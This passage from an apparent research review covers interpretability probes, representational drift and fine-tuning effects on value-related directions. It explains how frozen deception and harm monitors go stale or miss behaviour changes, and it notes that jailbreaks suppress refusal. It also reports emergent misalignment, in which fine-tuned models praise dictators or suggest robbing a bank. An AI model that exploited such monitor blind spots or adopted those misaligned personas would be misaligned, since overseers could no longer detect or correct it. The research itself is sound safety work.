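The first term comes from the activation, the second from the readout and the last from both changing together. Given "The keys to the cabinet", an early checkpoint of Pythia-1B ranked "is" above "are". When He and colleagues combined the same activation with the finished model's readout, "are" ranked higher. The activation already contained the information needed to choose the plural verb, but the early readout didn't yet use it correctly. In small models they trained from scratch, speeding up only the readout's learning closed this gap sooner.

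### Splits that come from the dictionary

A larger sparse autoencoder often splits a feature that a smaller one represents with a single latent. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) gives the example of a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, which a larger autoencoder replaced with separate latents for letters, digits and encoded characters in base64. Larger autoencoders also find some new features, but according to *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), only about a third of the latents were new when researchers doubled their number.

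The penalty on active latents encourages such splits. Shi and colleagues describe a test on artificial data with two true features. A dictionary of 1,000 random latents scored better than the best dictionary of two latents.

A related effect, feature absorption, could make deception look as if it had split. Suppose a network represents deceptiveness along a direction w₁ and falsehood along a perpendicular direction w₂, both of length 1. A misleading truth has the activation w₁ and a lie has w₁ + w₂. A dictionary with the directions w₁ and w₂ describes both kinds of statement exactly, but it uses two latents for every lie. A dictionary with w₁ and w₁ + w₂ is just as exact and uses only one latent per statement. If half of the deceptive statements are lies, the second dictionary lowers the average penalty from 1.5λ to about 1.2λ. It has one latent for misleading truths and another for lies,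 but none that responds to both, even though the network still represents what they have in common.

Shi and colleagues report a case in which a latent for words beginning with S did not activate on "short" because a latent for that word activated in its place. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning inevitably splits hierarchies, so a split in the dictionary doesn't show that the network lacks the general concept. Dictionaries that are too small instead merge features that tend to occur together.

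To tell a real split from an artefact, researchers can keep the dictionary the same size for every checkpoint, as a crosscoder does, and then repeat the analysis with other sizes and random starting points. A real split should keep appearing between the same two checkpoints. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) adds a test based on total description length. Giving the combination "A and B" its own latent always reduces the number of active latents, but specifying which ones are active takes more bits in a bigger dictionary. The split is worthwhile only if the total description gets shorter.

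Better evidence would come from changing the new latents one at a time to see whether they affect behaviour differently. Shi and colleagues discuss an apparent split in GPT-2 small, where at least ten latents together represented a single yes-or-no property. They found no study showing that the latents had distinct roles.

### Learning and forgetting a thousand renamed concepts

*How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracks 1,000 concepts through further training. Half are concrete, such as "dog", and half are abstract, such as "love". The researchers replaced the concepts' names with invented words so that models couldn't rely on what they already knew. The resulting dataset, FICO (short for "fictional concept"), contains 3,075 facts about what these things are, what they can do and where they are found. Different wordings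 of these facts make up 92,250 training examples.

The researchers trained GPT-2 Large and three newer models on FICO, then on a standard set of invented biographies to make them forget. The researchers tested 500 of the concepts using new wordings. A concept's learning score was the average rise in the logit of the correct answer during the first stage, and its forgetting score was the average fall during the second.

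Yao and colleagues also extracted a circuit for each concept, a small set of the network's internal connections that preserves at least 70% of the model's performance on facts about that concept. In GPT-2 Large, concepts with denser circuits tended to have higher scores for both learning (a rank correlation of 0.45) and forgetting (0.46). For random sets of connections of the same size, the correlations were close to zero.

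Concepts that the models learned more strongly were also the ones they forgot more. Among the fifth of concepts with the highest learning scores, the average logit reached 21.27 and then fell by 20.95. Part of this pattern comes from how the scores are defined. Learning is s₁ − s₀ and forgetting is s₁ − s₂, where s₀, s₁ and s₂ are the logits before training, after the first stage and after the second, so a high s₁ raises both scores. The best-learned concepts didn't necessarily end up weaker than the rest, but strong initial learning clearly didn't protect them from being forgotten.

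Replaying old examples during later training helps. In a test with recent real-world facts, GPT-2 Large gave the right answer only 1.93% of the time after training on the biographies. When Yao and colleagues mixed in examples of a random 1% of the earlier concepts, accuracy rose to 11.76%. Choosing the 1% of concepts with the densest circuits instead raised it to 22.49%.

They then trained each concept alongside closely, moderately or weakly related concepts. The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to the correct answer after this training.

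| Model | Closely related | Moderately related | Weakly related |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 57.5% | 67.2% | 75.9% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 75.4% | 81.1% | 87.7% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 78.1% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 80.7% | 82.8% | 88.1% |

Yao and colleagues tested whether related concepts interfere simply because their facts use the same words. After they removed all overlap in the answers and matched the types of fact, closely related concepts still lowered the probability by 11.6 percentage points compared with weakly related ones.

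The effect was harder to see in the largest model, LLaMA-3.1-8B. With groups of 100 related concepts, as in the other models, it scored between 85.1% and 86.7% in all three conditions. The figures in the table come from a comparison with groups of 20, which showed the difference more clearly. The gap between conditions was largest in the middle of training and then narrowed, so interference may mostly slow learning in larger models.

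Lies, misleading truths and bluffs are closely related, so learning about them together may be harder for a model than learning about unrelated things. But FICO tests whether a model can recall facts about a concept, not whether it sorts borderline cases correctly.

### Revising a category scheme on purpose

In *Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) directly tested how image classifiers sort cases. They kept the images the same and changed what the categories meant. Some revisions split a category, such as "vehicle" into "car" and "truck". Others merged two categories, such as huskies and malamutes into "northern dog", or changed which visible traits determine a bird's category.

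A classifier can't discover a pure change of meaning from unlabelled images. If the old and new labelling rules apply to the same distribution of images, the images are equally likely under both, so no test based on the images alone can identify the current rule better than guessing. The classifier needs a new definition, newly labelled examples or both.

Their method, SemReWrite, uses both, normally with four examples per changed concept. It estimates how much the revision affects each image and changes the image's representation in proportion. It also penalises changes to answers that should stay the same and suppresses answers that have become wrong. The table compares it with other approaches.

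| Approach | Correct on images the revision affects | Correct on unaffected images | Obsolete answers retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 51.6% | 94.2% | 41.8% |
| New written definitions only | 65.8% | 92.5% | 29.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.7% | 80.1% | 13.6% |
| Learning without Forgetting, an established method for preserving old knowledge | 76.2% | 92.1% | 24.6% |
| SemReWrite | 88.9% | 93.4% | 7.9% |

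Ordinary fine-tuning taught the network the new categories but made it less accurate on categories that should have stayed the same. Accuracy on images from those categories fell from 84.8% with one training example per changed concept to 74.2% with sixteen. The Learning without Forgetting method protected those categories but also kept more of the obsolete answers. Developers refining a system's concept of deception could run into either problem.

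Lamaakal and colleagues also put one classifier through five revisions in a row without resetting it. Its overall accuracy fell from 90.6% to 86.5%, while its accuracy on unaffected images fell only from 94.1% to 92.4%. These are good results, but the same team designed the method and the benchmark. A classifier with no update also got 51.6% of the affected images right, which is odd because their correct labels had supposedly changed.

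The method can't learn distinctions that the image doesn't show, such as whether a car has a private or a commercial registration. Consent to bluffing raises the same difficulty, because a bluff may use the same words as a lie.

### How a split can assign values by accident

Lamaakal and colleagues gave their classifiers new labels for the changed categories. But when a language model's concept splits during ordinary training, there may be no examples showing how a learned value should apply to each part.

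Suppose a network's activations consist of only two numbers, and it represents deception at (1, 0). Its readout, w = (−1, 0), gives deception a score of −1, and the network avoids things with negative scores. Further training then splits the concept into lying, misleading people with true statements, and bluffing in a game, but doesn't change the readout. Each new concept's score is w · h, where h is its position.

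| Concept | Position | Inherited score | After correcting misleading truths only | After correcting misleading truths and lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | (0.9, 0.44) | −0.9 | −1.31 | −1 |
| Misleading truths | (0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Bluffing in a game | (0.8, −0.6) | −0.8 | −0.74 | −0.18 |

The network now avoids bluffing more than it avoids misleading people with true statements. By the definition in Claude's constitution, this order is backwards if the players agreed to a game with bluffing. The scores depend only on how far each concept lies along the old direction, not on harm or consent. De Blanc's method works in much the same way, transferring utility by similarity in prediction.

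Further training could correct the readout. If developers train only on misleading truths until these score −1, the smallest sufficient change moves w to about (−1.25, −0.43). This makes the score for lying more negative than intended and hardly changes the score for bluffing. If they also train on lies, with a target of −1 for both, w becomes about (−0.76, −0.71) and the score for bluffing rises to −0.18, close to neutral.

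That improvement is luck, because if bluffing had been at (0.8, 0.6), it would have inherited the same −0.8, but training on lies and misleading truths would have moved it to −1.04. To be confident about bluffing, developers would have to know that the concept had split, and then include bluffing in the training or at least test it.

The example is much simpler than a real network. Real activations have thousands of numbers, which makes it much easier for a readout to treat related concepts differently. Later layers do more than multiply and add, and the training that splits a concept normally changes the readout at the same time. Inherited scores may therefore be short-lived, or may never appear in this form.

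### What nobody has yet measured

The closest evidence on value concepts comes from Minder and colleagues' comparison of Gemma's base and chat versions. They found several latents related to refusal, each with different triggers. One responded to requests for harmful instructions. Another responded strongly to a hostile remark about French people but not at all to a question about building a bomb. So "things to refuse" is probably not a single concept in this model. But Minder and colleagues couldn't tell whether chat training had created these latents or had changed what existing ones responded to, and they didn't trace the latents back to a single earlier concept.

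None of these studies follows a concept such as deception through a split and measures what happens to the value attached to it. Researchers could do this by training a model to distinguish between lies, misleading truths and bluffs, without rewarding or penalising any of them, and saving checkpoints during the training. They would fit a crosscoder to the checkpoints, check that the split was real, and test how often the model lied, misled with true statements or bluffed when it had something to gain. If values are inherited as in the invented case, the model should most readily choose the behaviour whose representation has the smallest component along the old direction for deception.

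## Whether a fixed probe still reads a concept after more training

Further training can also preserve a concept but change how the model encodes it, so a frozen probe may no longer read the concept. This is called representational drift, a term from neuroscientists, who found the same problem in living brains.

### Drift in the mouse brain

In *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex* (2017), Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues trained mice to run through a virtual T-shaped maze and turn left or right depending on whether the first walls were white or black. They spent a month recording neurons in the posterior parietal cortex, which links sensation to action, while the mice performed almost perfectly. The task depended on this area, since inhibiting it in other mice reduced correct choices from about 85% to just above chance.

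Individual neurons nevertheless kept changing what they responded to. On a given day, about 29% of the active neurons distinguished the two kinds of trial, but only about 2% of these did so on every day the researchers could identify them. The population as a whole still carried readable information for over a week. In *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026) later tracked over 110,000 neurons for up to 47 days and found drift in all four regions they recorded.

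*Stable task information from an unstable neural population* (Rule, Loback and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed the 2017 recordings. Among neurons strongly tuned to a location in the maze, 60% had changed their tuning after two weeks and 80% after 30 days. A decoder (a probe for brain activity) fitted on one day was less accurate the further away the test day was. Drift at right angles to the decoder's weights does no harm, because it leaves the weighted sum unchanged. But some of the drift was in other directions, so no fixed set of weights stayed as accurate as a decoder refitted each day. Changing the weights by about 12–25% per session was enough to keep up with the drift.

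The brain areas that read this activity may therefore adapt continually. *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout* (Micou and O'Leary, 2026) presents a decoder that adapts without seeing any correct answers after the first day. It uses its previous estimate of each neuron's tuning and the correlations between neurons. It works better when a few neurons change abruptly than when all of them shift slightly, and the recordings do contain abrupt changes.

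It is still unclear whether the brain works this way. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* proposes instead that cells become more or less excitable while the connections between them stay the same. An outside decoder would then become less accurate even though the brain's own readout needed no adjustment. Some apparent drift also comes from changes in what the animal takes in, as the title of *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* indicates. Researchers can rule out this cause in language models by giving two checkpoints the same text.

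### What a rotation does to a frozen probe

Suppose the activations for deceptive and honest statements form two round clouds of equal spread. Let d be the distance between their centres divided by the spread. A probe whose weights lie along the line between the centres gets the full separation d. If training turns that line by an angle θ and changes nothing else, the frozen probe gets

d_frozen = d cos θ

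The cosine is 0.91 at 25 degrees, 0.5 at 60 and 0 at 90. A refitted probe gets the full d again.

The effect on accuracy depends on how large d was to begin with. A common measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive statement scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. It is 1 for a perfect probe and 0.5 for guessing. With normally distributed scores, as Tsatsos (2026) shows in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*,

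AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This gives the following values for a frozen probe.

| Original separation d | AUC before | After 25° | After 60° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.92 |

A turn of 25 degrees hardly matters in any row. A turn of 60 degrees makes the weakest probe useless but leaves the strongest one usable. Even 60 degrees is far from a complete change, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly always within a few degrees of perpendicular.

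The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can miss another kind of failure. Suppose d is 2 and the probe flags every statement that scores above the midpoint between the clouds. It catches 84% of deceptive statements and wrongly flags 16% of honest ones. If training shifts every score up by one spread and the threshold stays fixed, the AUC is still 0.92, but the probe now flags half of the honest statements.

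### Probes that went stale

Developers increasingly run probes alongside deployed models to flag things like harmful requests. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) fitted four kinds of probe to two small chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, froze the probes, and measured their AUC after twelve kinds of model update. Repeating this across several layers and random seeds gave 2,520 cases.

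The probe's AUC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases where the update was quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely. A drop that large occurred in 43% of cases with LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, and in 54% of cases with QLoRA, which applies the same method to a quantised model. The AUC ended below 0.70 in about one in seven fine-tuned cases and in none of the cases where the model was only quantised.

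The four kinds of probe differed widely. The last column of the table below applies the formula above to Duan's medians. It is only a rough guide, since the medians mix quantised and fine-tuned models.

| What the probe detects | Median AUC before | Median change | Cases with a drop of 0.05 or more | Separation kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57% | about 69% |
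| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 36% | about 88% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21% | about 88% |
| Requests a model should refuse | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% | about 92% |

The last three probes kept similar shares of their separation, so much of the difference between them seems to come from how much separation they started with. The privacy probe started with the least and also lost a larger share. Duan suggests that personal details are a fine-grained feature that fine-tuning easily displaces. Two of the seven fine-tuning conditions also trained the models specifically on handling personal information.

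The concepts had mostly survived. In 42 cases that Duan checked, a retrained probe recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also repaired stale probes without labels by running the same prompts through the old and new models, fitting a linear map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applying the frozen probe to the result. This worked in all 111 stale cases in a separate test. The standard was lenient (recovering half the lost AUC, or getting above 0.70), but the privacy probes returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. The repair failed when Duan shuffled the pairs of activations, so the map's flexibility alone doesn't explain its success. The method requires keeping a copy of the old model.

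Reinforcement learning can also make a fixed probe less accurate. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave models a list that paired names with tasks, followed by some distracting text, and then asked which task belonged to one of the names. A probe predicted the answer from the models' activations. As Olmo-3-7B went through reinforcement learning on code, the accuracy of a probe frozen at the start fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792.

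A refitted linear probe can get worse even when no information has disappeared, if the model has started to encode the pairing of a name with a task in a way that no single direction captures. Ravulapalli and Chadha are therefore right to reject the conclusion that about half of the loss was movement and the other half was information disappearing. The pairing is also a temporary fact from the prompt, and a lasting concept such as harm may behave differently.

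### Probes that carried over

Tsatsos found much less damage after what looks like heavier training. He fitted probes for unsafe requests to four base models with 7 to 32 billion weights. He then applied the probes unchanged to two successors of each model: the developer's chat model and a distilled model trained further on 800,000 examples that DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, had helped produce.

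The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. Yet the probes' AUC, which started between 0.88 and 0.93, changed by −0.011 to +0.027. On a separate set of prompts, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. None of these changes would count as a large drop by Duan's standard.

Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from irrelevant labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Distillation rotated them by similar amounts, so the rotation wasn't specific to safety. On the distilled models, the probes kept 88–98% of the available separation, more than the 82–86% that the cosine rule predicts. A probe's weights don't lie exactly along the line between the two averages, so part of the rotation may have been at right angles to the weights, like the harmless drift in mice. But this pattern comes from four models and didn't hold consistently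 for the chat versions.

The frozen probes also benefited because the successors separated safe from unsafe prompts better than the base models did. For Llama-3.1-8B, the frozen probe's score fell by 0.011, from 0.908 on the base model to 0.897 on the distilled one. A new probe fitted to the distilled model scored 0.930, which is 0.033 higher than the frozen probe. Comparing a frozen probe only with its own past score can therefore understate the effect of drift.

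Probes can also keep working through much of pretraining. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. One fitted to OLMo3-7B after 200,000 steps had an AUC of 0.764 at that point and 0.751 at the final pretraining checkpoint. The AUC of another, fitted to Apertus-8B after 400,000 steps, fell from 0.781 to 0.743 by 2.6 million steps.

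This is weaker evidence for stable directions than it may seem, because the successful probe was a small network that took in activations from every layer. A linear probe scored only 0.581 even on the checkpoint it was fitted to, and a probe that added LoRA weights to the model fell from 0.674 to 0.568 over the same training. The successful probe may also have relied partly on how hard each question was, which hardly depends on the checkpoint. When Liu and colleagues added noise to a model's weights, the model's average score fell from 0.498 to 0.292, but the probe predicted a smaller fall, from 0.516 to 0.456. The probe's AUC stayed above 0.75 throughout.

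### Why the results differ

Duan's and Tsatsos's findings conflict less than they appear to from their headline numbers. Duan's most stable probe, the one for requests a model should refuse, used XSTest, a set of prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share the same alarming words. Tsatsos trained his probes on XSTest too, and both found that frozen probes usually still work on these prompts after more training. Tsatsos also chose the layers where the two classes were easiest to separate, while Duan averaged over six fixed layers, some of which presumably separated them poorly.

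The type of training is a poor guide to how far the activations move. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos also tried three or four models trained by reinforcement learning alone. Their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, and the probes' AUC changed by at most 0.002. But Ravulapalli and Chadha's frozen probe lost 0.150 in accuracy after reinforcement learning on code. Quantisation is more predictable because it is meant to keep the model's outputs the same, whereas fine-tuning isn't designed to preserve the activations.

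The result also depends on the measure. At their default threshold, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous on the base models and 38–68% on the distilled models, although their AUC on that prompt set barely changed. Duan's probe for harmful requests similarly lost a median of only 0.024 in AUC, but the share of harmful requests it caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by ten percentage points. A monitor that checks millions of conversations needs a low false-alarm rate, so AUC alone overstates how well these probes would work in one.

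### Information lost, moved or left unread

A model's own readout may fail even when a refitted probe works. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the two separately in *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*. They trained small language models on a series of classification tasks, such as sorting news by topic, and then tested them on all the tasks. After plain fine-tuning, average accuracy was 11%, compared with 96% for models trained on all the tasks at once. When the researchers then retrained only the readout in the network's last step, accuracy rose to 75%.

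Kim and colleagues retrained the model's last step on each task before testing it, so their results estimate how much was recoverable. With a method that also trains the model to imitate a teacher's answers, this retraining raised accuracy from 41% to 96%. Nearly everything these models appeared to have forgotten was still in their activations, but the output step no longer read it correctly. Plain fine-tuning did more lasting damage, though only on some tasks. Retraining the last step recovered almost everything on one set and left a gap of about 44 percentage points on another.

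Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, examined image classifiers in finer detail, using a sparse autoencoder fitted after one task and kept fixed while the network learned others. Many of its latents stopped activating, but a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, much like Duan's repair, restored a large share of them. Over ten successive tasks, more latents stopped activating, and for most training methods the map restored slightly fewer of them. Evidently, both movement and real loss can accumulate during training. Filus and colleagues call a latent "lost" only if the map can't restore it and a new classifier never correctly detects it. This standard probably undercounts the losses that matter in practice.

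Refitting a probe can also hide a change in the model. Kim and colleagues warn that a new probe may compensate for a representation that has become weaker. The researchers' labels can cause a similar problem. Suppose a model has stopped treating true but misleading statements as deceptive, but the researchers still label them deceptive. A probe refitted on those labels may still find some combination of features that picks the statements out. It would then detect the researchers' concept in the model's activations, even though the model no longer sorts statements that way.

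The table shows what each kind of change would look like for a system that avoids deception, assuming any movement is large enough to affect the frozen probe.

| What training did | Frozen probe | Refitted probe | System's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the information about deception | Fails | Fails | No longer avoids deception reliably |
| Moved the information, and the system's readout with it | Fails | Works | Unchanged |
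| Moved the information but not the readout | Fails | Works | No longer avoids deception reliably |
| Changed only the readout | Works | Works | May deceive freely |

A probe can go stale even when the system's values haven't changed, as in the second row. Refitting the probe won't distinguish that system from the one in the third row; only testing their behaviour will.

Which of those two rows applies may depend on what the new training covers. Gradient descent adjusts a readout when its mistakes raise the error on the training data. If the new data never give the system a chance to deceive, training doesn't directly correct the deception readout as the activations change. Ravulapalli and Chadha's results fit this idea but don't establish it. During reinforcement learning on code, which didn't directly reward remembering the pairs, the model's own accuracy on lists of ten pairs fell from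 0.590 to 0.510, while a refitted probe in the same comparison showed no clear trend.

The last row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on a monitor, because both probes keep working even though the system's behavior changes. A small update can cause this. The following example is adapted from one that Ravulapalli and Chadha use to separate information from output. Let Z be 1 if a statement the system is about to make is deceptive and 0 if it is honest, and suppose the activations record Z exactly. The system gives "say it" a score of 0 and "hold back" a score of Z − 0.5, and takes the option with the higher score, so it holds back deceptive statements and makes honest ones. Now suppose an update changes the second score to Z − 2, which is always negative. The system then makes every statement, deceptive or honest. The update doesn't change the activations, so a probe frozen beforehand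 still identifies each deceptive statement perfectly.

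## How value-related directions and behaviour move together under fine-tuning

In the invented case of the system that starts making deceptive statements, the behaviour changed but the activations did not. In real models, further training usually changes both. Researchers track directions for traits such as refusal or power-seeking during fine-tuning, and test the models' behaviour at the same checkpoints, to find out how closely activations and behaviour are connected.

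### Extracting a direction from contrasting examples

To find a direction for refusal, researchers run harmful and harmless requests through a model and record the activation at the last token of each. They average each group and subtract:

r = μ₊ − μ₋

Here μ₊ is the average for harmful requests and μ₋ the average for harmless ones. Scaling r to length 1 leaves only its direction. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that removing this direction from a chat model's activations largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

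For sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong), one group of examples has sycophantic answers and the other has non-sycophantic answers to similar questions. For power-seeking, one group has choices that gain influence and the other has neutral choices. The two examples in any pair also differ in accidental ways, so *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) averages over hundreds of varied pairs.

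Averaging doesn't remove systematic differences. For example, the model is about to refuse harmful requests but not harmless ones, so the two groups differ in refusal as well as harmfulness. *Minionese* (2026) describes an experiment that separated the two by reading a harmfulness direction from the request itself and a refusal direction just after it. Under some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, the model still represented the request as harmful, but its disposition to refuse was suppressed.

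### Fifteen kinds of behaviour before and after task training

In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four chat models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights on either mathematics or coding. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates reference solutions, and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, in which a program scores the model's solutions. Before and after training, they tested 15 dimensions of behaviour, including refusal, truthfulness, sycophancy, bias, power-seeking and acceptance of shutdown.

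Supervised fine-tuning shifted the scores by an average of 4.96 percentage points in either direction, compared with 1.53 for reinforcement learning. Of 60 combinations of model and measure, 18 clearly shifted under supervised fine-tuning and 3 under reinforcement learning. The supervised changes ranged from −26.00 to +18.44 points and were good about as often as they were bad. So training on mathematics or code shifts some values, for better or worse, in directions that are hard to predict.

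The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method, because the reinforcement learning runs also used a learning rate two to four times lower, took fewer than half as many steps and included a small penalty for moving away from the original model. Elcock and colleagues ran each combination of model, method and task only once.

They tested the effect of such a penalty separately, by adding a term to the supervised training loss:

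L = L_SFT + β D(π‖π₀)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which de Blanc used to compare world models. Here it compares the next-token probabilities of the model in training, π, with those of the original, π₀. On two of the models, raising β from 0 to 0.05, 0.10 and 0.50 reduced the average shift from 4.68 points to 4.26, 3.80 and 2.29. The penalty discourages good changes as well as bad ones, because it measures only distance from the original.

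To see what had happened inside the models, Elcock and colleagues extracted directions for seven concepts and calculated a separation ratio for each:

ratio = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ after training / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ before training

In one model trained on mathematics with β = 0.05, the ratio for refusal was 0.87, meaning that the distance between the two averages shrank to 87% of its original value. The ratio rose to 0.92 with stronger penalties. Supervised fine-tuning reduced this distance for several concepts, especially refusal and power-seeking, while reinforcement learning left the distances largely unchanged.

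Changes in these distances went together with changes in behaviour for all seven concepts.

| Concept | Correlation with behaviour | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | −0.95 | −0.98 to −0.88 |
| Refusal | 0.81 | 0.54 to 0.92 |
| Self-awareness | 0.81 | 0.60 to 0.93 |
| Sycophancy | −0.78 | −0.91 to −0.49 |
| Stereotyping | 0.69 | 0.38 to 0.88 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown) | 0.65 | 0.29 to 0.85 |
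| Coordination with other AI systems | 0.57 | 0.19 to 0.82 |

The correlations are strong, but the width of the intervals implies only about 20 trained models per concept, all fine-tuned from the same four models. Most of the behaviour tests compare the probabilities a model gives to two written answers, so they don't show whether a model that picks the power-seeking option less often would also seek less power when carrying out a task.

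Elcock and colleagues suggest two explanations for the negative signs. The first is that some directions may encode the absence of a behaviour, but this can't be the reason, because swapping μ₊ and μ₋ doesn't change the distance between them. The second, that some behaviour scores run the opposite way, could explain them. A shrinking distance doesn't by itself indicate a problem.

The ratio also doesn't measure changes in direction. If training turns the line between the two averages by 90 degrees without shortening it, the ratio is still 1, although a frozen probe would fail. The ratio doesn't account for the spread within each group either. If the spread shrinks by the same proportion as the distance, the ratio falls, but a refitted probe separates the groups as well as before.

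Behaviour and representations did not always move together during training. Sycophancy, for example, got worse early in supervised fine-tuning and then partly recovered, while the models' representations kept moving further from where they started. A model can apparently reach similar behaviour with different internal representations, so a passing score late in training doesn't mean that the original disposition has returned in the same form.

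### How far the refusal direction turns

Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, measured the angle between the refusal directions before and during fine-tuning, which the separation ratio leaves out. They trained LLaMA2, LLaMA3 and Qwen2 for ten epochs (passes through the data) on a mixture of logic problems and general conversation. They extracted the refusal direction again at successive checkpoints and calculated its cosine similarity with the original.

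The direction kept turning throughout training in all three models, most sharply within the first epoch. In the two LLaMA models, it turned more in deeper layers, which are closer to the output. In Qwen2, it turned most in the middle layers, though it also turned a lot in the deep layers.

Comparing whole activations can hide a change like this. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned a small Gemma model on four tasks and found that its activations kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 with the originals. When the same activations were passed through a sparse autoencoder made for the original model, the similarity of the latents in a late layer fell as low as 0.557. The first measure may understate the change because activations often share a large component that hardly changes, while the second may overstate it because a latent can switch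 off after a small change. Subtracting one average activation from another, as Du and colleagues did, at least cancels whatever all the activations share.

They suspected that the turning direction was one reason why fine-tuned models refuse fewer harmful requests. To test this, they added a penalty for changing each training example's position along the original refusal direction. With hidden state x and direction r, the penalty at each layer and token is

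|r · x_now − r · x_before|

A small weight on this penalty (0.1 or 0.2) reduced both the drift and the loss of safety without hurting task performance. A weight of 1 or 2 made the model safer still but interfered with learning. Most of the drift happens early, so results improved when the penalty was strong at the start and then relaxed, and when 1,000 safety examples were added.

This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers intervened on the representation and the behaviour changed. But the penalty fixes where examples lie along the old direction and only indirectly limits how far the direction turns, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two matters. Showing that the refusal direction matters more than any other would also require a comparison with an equally strong penalty along a random direction.

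### Narrow training that shifts a model's general character

Sometimes a model's position changes so much that it seems to take on a different character. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on narrow harmful data makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes the original result, in which Betley and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the bad behaviour on unrelated subjects largely disappeared, so the implied motive seems to matter more than the code.

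*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports the same effect in GPT-4o after fine-tuning on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also produced misalignment.

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents, fitted on pretraining text. They picked the 1,000 latents whose activity rose most after fine-tuning, added each one's direction to the original model's activations, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. Adding or subtracting a direction is called steering. The most effective latent represented what they call a "toxic persona". Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away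 from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that fine-tuning four open-weight models strengthened features for deception, manipulation, sarcasm and jailbreak personas, and weakened features for safety and for being an assistant. Steering a single feature could make as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned.

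Nadaf looked for the persona before any harmful training. He had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process the same answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Since the answer was identical, the difference in activations came from the description of the speaker. The resulting directions in four unrelated subjects, including code, overlapped about 657 times as much as random directions would.

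A model can also move along such an axis without any training. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links chat models' default character to a single direction and reports that some natural conversations gradually push a model away from the assistant end. The model's position on the axis changes during these conversations, but its weights and the concepts stored in them stay the same.

### A new position or new concepts

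Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, measured position directly. They extracted directions for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy and confidence from four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, each from a different family. During fine-tuning, they ran 115 neutral prompts through each checkpoint and averaged the activations. The movement along trait t is

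Δsₜ = (h̄ₖ − h̄₀) · dₜ

where h̄₀ is the average before training, h̄ₖ the average at checkpoint k, and dₜ the direction for the trait. Each checkpoint therefore has seven numbers. Across 48 runs, a single combination of the seven accounted for 78.6% of the variation. Moving along it meant less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking. The trait directions overlap, which could have exaggerated this figure, but one dimension still dominated after the researchers corrected for the overlap.

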